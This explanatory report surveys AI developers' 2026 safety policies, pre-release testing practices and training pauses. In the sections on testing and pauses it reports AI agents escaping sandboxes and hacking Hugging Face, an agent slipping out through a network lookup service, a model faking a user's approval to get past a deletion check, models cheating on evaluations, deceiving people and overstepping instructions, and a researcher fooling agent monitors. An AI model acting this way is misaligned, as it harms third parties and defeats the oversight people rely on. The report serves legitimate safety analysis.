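Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

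| | Policy until February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for going ahead | Safeguards keep risk below "acceptable levels" | Benefits to the world justify the risk |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or hold back release | Disclose the gap; a pause is optional unless certain conditions about competitors apply |
| Future safeguards | Conditions for training and launching models | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
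| Evidence of safety | Tests and lists of required safeguards | A written argument about the overall risk |

A model crosses the misalignment threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive systems, and it is capable enough of independent action and deception that serious sabotage is plausible. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage.

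The safety argument can be simple at first, because a model with limited abilities can't do much damage. As models improve, Anthropic expects the argument to rely more on restricting what they can access, reviewing their code, monitoring them and testing whether they tend to deceive people. Once models do much of the company's research, its policy also calls for checking whether they have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

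Anthropic's own commitment is weaker than this recommendation. The company promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the recommended standard for misalignment but "cannot make guarantees", partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

Anthropic lists its goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. They include recording all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its filters against biological weapons, and compared the results with what outside hackers had found for rewards. A public target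 can evidently lead to useful work without the threat of a pause. This doesn't show that the company would accept a long delay to meet a harder target. Anthropic can also change the targets, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it can't reach it.

### Weighing benefits against risks

In every Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, and if so why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, as they did under the earlier process. Anthropic intends the comparison to cover benefits and drawbacks for the world, not just for the company.

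Weighing benefits against risks is different from setting a limit on risk. An AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 however useful it was, but it would pass a test of whether benefits justify risks if its expected benefits were large enough. In the economic models of Jones and Bostrom, this reasoning can justify very high risks when AI is expected to save many lives. Anthropic doesn't specify how to measure the benefits, how much weight to give future generations, or a level of risk that no benefit could justify.

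A comparison of benefits and risks can also be stricter than a limit on risk. It could rule out a model with a very small risk and almost no benefit, or one that would be nearly as beneficial if released after another month of safety work. But Anthropic requires itself to explain only why the benefits justify the risks, not why it didn't wait.

Some of the checks on this decision are internal. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. Before July 2026, it had to share that version with all staff with regular clearance. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions the policy constrains, can propose changes to it, including ones that loosen it, but the board must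 approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In his November essay, Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This very general limit demands much less of the company than its old policy, under which it would have paused if it lacked specific safeguards, even if it was confident of building them eventually.

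Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new frontier models until safety and security measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it on its own judgement.

### A threshold that Anthropic has met

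Anthropic's new policy sets requirements for a company that reaches a dangerous level of ability. A company reaches the threshold for automated AI research if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up progress.

The second requires Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the normal rate. If models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, they would have to become 81 times more powerful, which is two normal years of progress (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

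In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research while progress from other sources slows down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. This applies even if progress would be far slower without AI, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which a steady rate doesn't indicate. But AI may still be doing most of the research in that case, and people may understand less and less of it, so the accident risk could be high even though the threshold isn't met.

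Even the narrower question was hard to answer. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is probably smaller than the error in the estimate, so a rule that depends on that gap can't settle whether the models crossed the threshold.

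On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold on its own. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

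Basing the decision on forecasts of progress is the cautious choice, because progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. It also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts.

Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. At this stage, Anthropic plans to keep records of AI development, do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and produce Risk Reports with outside review. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it required Anthropic to have the corresponding safeguards in place before training or deploying models that met it.

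### The November statement

Eight days after the filing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories publicly declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself even as it warns that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety published a statement about Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. The Center criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. It also accused the company of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

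The charge about pausing is accurate. The word "quietly" fits the November threshold decision better than the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The statement's supporters include safety researchers, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its image without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and the statement proposes no limit. It describes competitors as part of the same race and doesn't claim they are safer. It singles out Anthropic because the company uses its reputation for safety to advance its interests.

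### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to Anthropic's old promise. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The development requirement matters because accidents can happen before release.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cyber ability if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI designed the category mainly for misuse, but the same abilities matter for accidents. Under the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

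OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now its strongest public model. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, provided it has stronger safeguards. OpenAI writes the standard for those safeguards, and its leadership decides whether a model meets it. A strict reading of "halt" would give outsiders some protection only if they could see when the halt began, what standard ended it and how OpenAI tested the safeguards.

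The company's rules for misalignment are less developed, since most of its scale for loss of control is still exploratory. The company could therefore rate a model Critical for what it can do to computer networks while still working out how to rate the model's tendency to do those things without permission.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers also have frameworks, with very different rules for loss of control. Some of the versions compared here are from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often.

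| Company and version | What triggers action | What counts as acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Expert-level work on long tasks, combined with reliably evading detection | Leaders judge the safeguards sufficient | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control | Safeguards reduce the added chance of severe harm to an "acceptable level" | Internal safety and governance bodies |
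| Meta, February 2025 | No threshold for loss of control | No standard for loss of control | Senior leaders, for the risks it covers |
| xAI, August 2025 | A high rate of lying in a test of honesty | The model lies in fewer than half of cases | xAI staff |

Google DeepMind's policy sets two levels for loss of control. At the lower level, the main proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The higher level covers models that might undermine control despite such monitoring, and in 2025 Google was still researching what to do about them. The need for an answer could become urgent if more models can control what they write in their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra can, because the monitor would then be less reliable.

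Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its written rules for those risks were strict. Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the danger. But a model prone to sabotage could have passed if it was safe from misuse. In 2026 Meta replaced the framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control.

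xAI is unusual in having a numerical limit for loss of control. It uses MASK, a test that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie, and it accepts a rate of dishonesty below 50%. The advantage is that outsiders can run the same test and see whether a model passes. But the figure isn't a probability of catastrophe, and a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass. Honesty in such a test is also weak evidence about sabotage or recklessness.

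### How the frameworks compare with other industries

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed comparison of company frameworks in December 2025. Its researchers assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Companies could improve a great deal by learning from each other, but the remaining 48% would require practices that no framework fully contained.

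Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The companies also lacked systematic ways to look for unknown risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, which a company can't do until it has stated that level.

The scores measure what companies have written, so they are a poor guide to how safe the companies are. A developer with a vague policy would score badly however careful it was in practice, and it could score well by publishing a detailed policy that it didn't follow. The criteria are also based on the view that methods from older industries suit AI, which is open to doubt where those methods require reliable probabilities. But employees, regulators and the public can hold a company to its written policy, and a low score means that the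 policy commits the company to little.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all published new frameworks since the assessment, though it isn't clear that SaferAI's findings influenced any of them. Meta's new framework covers loss of control, which was an obvious omission from its earlier one. Anthropic began publishing much more about its overall risk, but moved further from setting a fixed point at which it would pause.

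## What determines how long a model is tested before release?

The launch date has usually determined how long a company tests a model, although an alarming result can postpone the launch. Safety frameworks do little to prevent launch dates from dictating the length of testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which specify when or how often the company must test. But a company can obey a rule to test every model before release by testing for three days or for three months.

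### From training to release

Developers start testing a model before training ends, using copies saved along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, says the company bases its final decision on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse.

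| Step | A known example of its length | Can testers use an earlier version? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Two or six hours per attempt in one hacking test | Yes, but staff repeat important tests on the final version |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour | 74 hours by one outside firm | Partly, because safeguards need testing in their final form |
| Outside evaluation of a model's abilities | 10 business days | Partly |
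| Outside review of the company's test methods | Several weeks | Mostly |

Automated attempts can run at the same time, so a thousand needn't take much longer than one. Testing that depends on people is slower, partly because the company has to find experts and book their time. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, five biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic could start its tests with people before the final model was ready because participants generally used an earlier snapshot, without the usual safeguards.

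The review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, took several weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders could have repeated the company's experiments, so assessors checked its methods and results instead. OpenAI changed some of its tests in response, which it could do only because the review finished before the launch.

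The write-up and sign-off come last, so they are the easiest steps to shorten. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, the staff running the tests warned the company's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after six months of testing. Testers found some of the model's worrying abilities only after two months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*. By April 2025, people testing OpenAI's new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

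GPT-4o came between the two. The fullest account, a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, reports that OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date and that the company invited employees to a launch party before safety testing began. Staff then fitted the tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Many expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new safety process as an afterthought.

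A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held rehearsals in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it made a bad result much easier to act on, but it couldn't help with dangers that a one-week test would miss.

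OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Less than a year later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing time and resources, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One person testing o3 called the approach "a recipe for disaster". METR, which also tested o3, said it had "relatively little time" (*AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, TechTwisted).

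OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Former staff objected that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints instead of the final model, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical.

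The reply is partly persuasive. Staff can reuse tests they built for an earlier model, and a new model that closely resembles its predecessor needs less investigation than GPT-4 did. But efficiency doesn't explain why OpenAI left out some tests. The company had committed to giving models extra training on dangerous tasks to see what they could then do, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models.

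In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff at Anthropic warned CEO Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). The staff offered to work through the night and finish further tests within 72 hours. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he turned down the offer because people working that way wouldn't do a good job.

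After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. The company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have let it weaken the model or block some of its answers instead of holding back the release. This was a misuse risk, but it shows that a serious safety question can arise shortly before a routine launch and that the answer may depend heavily on one executive.

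### How long outsiders get

In the 2026 cases where the length of access was published, outside evaluators still had only days or weeks. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It could read the model's reasoning, and Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR used only three tests of its own and called the result a preliminary assessment.

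METR (2026) lists the access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but not the number of days it had for testing. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

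| Evaluator and model | Time before release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | The model with visible reasoning, and company information |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | The final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, and company information |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Not stated | Versions that don't refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of a safety monitor |
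| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.1 | None | None |

In the last case, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). This is surprising because the two had worked closely before. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute also tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the institute had tested its predecessor under similar restrictions.

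The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the American government, has a budget of about $10 million this year, while the British institute has £360 million in government funding. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the American center found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These findings don't show how long the center had access to the model.

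Anthropic considers the findings of outside evaluators when deciding whether to launch a model. It brings them in under the framework it uses to comply with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with California law. Across the industry, the time outside evaluators get with a model has ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days.

### Whether riskier models get more time

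If tests can reduce risk, a developer should spend longer testing a model that seems more dangerous. There are some signs that developers do this. Anthropic extended its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of a specific fear, and it may leave out its most demanding investigations, such as trials with human volunteers, for models that don't advance the frontier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 to strengthen its security, although the extra time was for safeguards and not necessarily for tests.

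Over a longer period, testing appears to have decreased as models became more capable and risky. OpenAI's testing time shrank between GPT-4 and o3, while its models became much more capable. The British institute lost its early access to Mythos 5.1 soon after Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions in its hacking tests.

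These cases suggest that companies plan their tests around a launch date and extend them if they find something alarming, but there are too few cases to be sure. The first few days of testing are then especially important, because a problem that takes two months to find can't delay a launch scheduled after one week. Companies don't routinely publish the dates on which tests began and ended, so outsiders can't properly compare how long successive models were tested. When a member of the British Parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access, the minister answered in January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

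### How many trials a rare failure needs

Tests lasting days rather than months can find common failures. The British institute did 122 runs of its hacking tests over four days in July 2026, and the agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of them, or about one in 12, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use would be different.

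Rare failures are much harder to find. The limit of about 3/n after n clean trials comes from the chance that all n runs go well, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the model fails in a share p of runs. Testers can rule out a failure rate once this chance is down to 5%. For a rate of one in 10,000:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

Testers therefore need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 runs in total, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion.

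| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

Anthropic's main automated check for misaligned behaviour consists of about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model tries to provoke the new one into behaving badly. If the new model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a particular failure in each session, there would be a two-in-three chance that the failure never appeared. The sessions are spread across about 2,100 scenarios, so a failure that occurs in only one scenario could appear in only about two sessions.

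The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because a session designed to provoke bad behaviour should reveal more than an ordinary task. But the company accepts the basic point, writing that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. It considers this an inherent limit of such tests.

One in 10,000 isn't an especially demanding standard for a widely used model. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. A rate just below that would mean almost 1,000 workarounds in ten million responses. In one case, the model invented a quotation from a user to get past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion.

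Developers can shorten testing by using more computers to run trials at the same time. If each trial takes an hour, running 125 at a time would produce 30,000 in ten days. But a person who spent five minutes reading each one would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Developers therefore use AI models to review most of the results, and these models can miss things. During outside tests of Fable 5.1, the model read files beyond its permitted environment in one of thousands of trials. When the outside partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test, and nobody had noticed. More trials of Fable 5 wouldn't have helped, because the records already contained the evidence.

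How much a test reveals depends on its budget as well as its length. The British institute warned in July 2026 that tests with a small computing budget can understate a model's abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026), so ten days of cheap tests may reveal less than two days of expensive ones.

### Tests that have stopped working

Extra days add little when the test itself can no longer measure the model. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

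| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. Even with cheating excluded, the plausible range was 13 to 11,400 hours. Another month of testing with the same tasks wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating, and METR would have needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes. Evaluators can build such tasks before a model exists, so preparing them early may help more than delaying the launch.

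Deeper access can also be more useful than extra time with a finished model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a misaligned model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this weakness in the monitoring.

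### Risk that begins before release

Accident risk can begin with internal use, so even a thorough test before release may come too late. OpenAI found one of its models taking misaligned actions during internal use. It built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. The company then resumed internal use of the model. These steps were sensible, but OpenAI designed the safeguard only after the accidents had happened.

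Using a model internally for longer gives its developer more evidence about its alignment, but also prolongs exposure to the risks of that use. Anthropic was less confident in its evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1 than of Mythos 5, because employees had used the newer model less.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing in stages. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before any internal use, so at least one test came before accident risk began. Staff could then give the model more access as evidence accumulated. For misalignment, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company, including its internal models, much more promising than assessments of a single model at public release.

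## When have developers held back a model or a training run because of accident risk?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided at least five times to hold back a model or a training run because of accident risk. Most of these decisions followed misbehaviour that the company had already seen, and neither company publicly justified any of them with an estimated probability of catastrophe.

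| Decision | How long | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, July | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run | Agents hack another company |
| Anthropic pauses training, summer | Several weeks | Models take unauthorised actions in tests |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Until it has fixed and retested its network controls | An agent gets out of a closed test |
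| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Permanently | The model deceives people and oversteps instructions in tests |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic had earlier held back the first version of Claude for longer, roughly six months, because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was.

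### The Hugging Face breach

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased OpenAI model. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that they were trying to complete an internal test and treated Hugging Face as a possible source of useful models and data. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026).

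Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, so this was an accident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in afterward, thought the agents were seeking a high score and not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a new model that was not involved in the breach, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards even during development.

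OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the breach, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it discovered the attack. Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls.

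OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. It said that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI therefore spends about $1 on monitoring for every $5 it spends on running those models.

OpenAI cited the breach and a capability threshold that Astra might have crossed, but no probability of catastrophe. This is the clearest case of a written threshold contributing to a delay, since a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold in mid-August until security was strengthened. But the threshold can't explain the first restrictions, which came before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra.

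Before the breach, OpenAI hadn't monitored every research run in which a model used tools. The pause led it to require automated detectors for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as Sol. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore go on misbehaving for about an hour even if everything worked as designed, which is a long time for software that can attack many systems at once.

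OpenAI released the new model as GPT-6 Astra in September. It had trained Astra to respect security restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reported that, judging by the company's later tests, the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, OpenAI had protected the public less well from its own experiments than from its released models.

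### Anthropic's summer pause

At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most by Mythos 5. In some of them, a model tried to set up false identities online or to slip harmful code into open-source software, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

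ABC News notes that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test, whereas in the other hacks reported that summer, people had given the model internet access on purpose or by mistake. OpenAI had to find out how its barrier failed, while Anthropic's problem was partly a missing barrier and partly that the model took harmful actions to finish its task once it was online.

During this period Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as the model works, blocks anything resembling an escape attempt and alerts a person. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic is known to have given up training time and the work of about 150 product engineers, whom it had been moving to security since April.

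Nolan's account of the pause gives no estimated chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's August Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment after the same incidents but didn't announce a general slowdown. Axios reported at the time that the company was "not slowing development broadly". That may have been true even during the pause, if the pause covered only some training runs. So people outside Anthropic had little idea how much work had stopped until the company told them.

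Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so the pause evidently didn't delay its launches for long. More controlled internal use would have strengthened the limited evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1, but a pause in training doesn't necessarily give staff more time for it.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new controls failed on 20 September. An agent working on an information-search task did not have permission to use the internet, but it could still reach a service that looks up the network addresses of websites, and it used this service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said it was pausing the training of its most advanced models, the second such pause in less than three months.

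The agent seems to have done little harm by questioning a chatbot. The escape mattered because it was the first that OpenAI had reported since strengthening its sandboxes in August, and it revealed a gap that a more dangerous agent could also have used. The company had relied on those sandboxes when it argued for resuming work. When a minor accident reveals that a safeguard doesn't work, developers should also raise their estimate of the risk of a serious one.

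OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming of the system. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training toward safety. Again, OpenAI cited a failure in its controls, not a probability of catastrophe.

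Chen also attributed the known break-outs to a few models tested in May and June under flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. That explanation doesn't cover the September escape, which happened under the new procedures. In another possible exception reported by Kahn, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

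OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same week it announced the pause (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company can keep selling finished models while it stops training new ones. A short pause therefore costs much less than halting the whole business, but it leaves any risk from the finished models in place.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

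Three days after announcing its second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The company's tests had found high levels of deception, and the model tended to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of how it reported its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

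These two faults are worse together, because if a model oversteps its instructions and hides what it did, people may not know there is damage to undo. Beaumont reports that the model had also become more persistent. Persistence helps with long tasks and was part of the improvement OpenAI wanted, but it also makes a model more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better top model, depending on the planned October date. For a company with strong competitors, that delay is a real but modest disadvantage.

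OpenAI attached no probability of catastrophe to the safety bar the model had missed. It may have needed only a comparison with the previous model. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, and a successor that was less honest about its actions would have been hard to defend whatever the absolute risk. But a safety rule based on that comparison would allow any model that behaved slightly better than the last one, even if greater ability made a similar rate of misbehaviour more dangerous.

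Another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed within a month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.2 Astra came three weeks later with stricter safeguards against hacking, which might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Those safeguards wouldn't by themselves correct a tendency to deceive or overstep. The most useful evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem would be a comparison of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the two evaluations where the cancelled model did badly.

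The newer model was also better at improving AI systems, a capability that matters for accidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it High for this ability.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then provide. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision.

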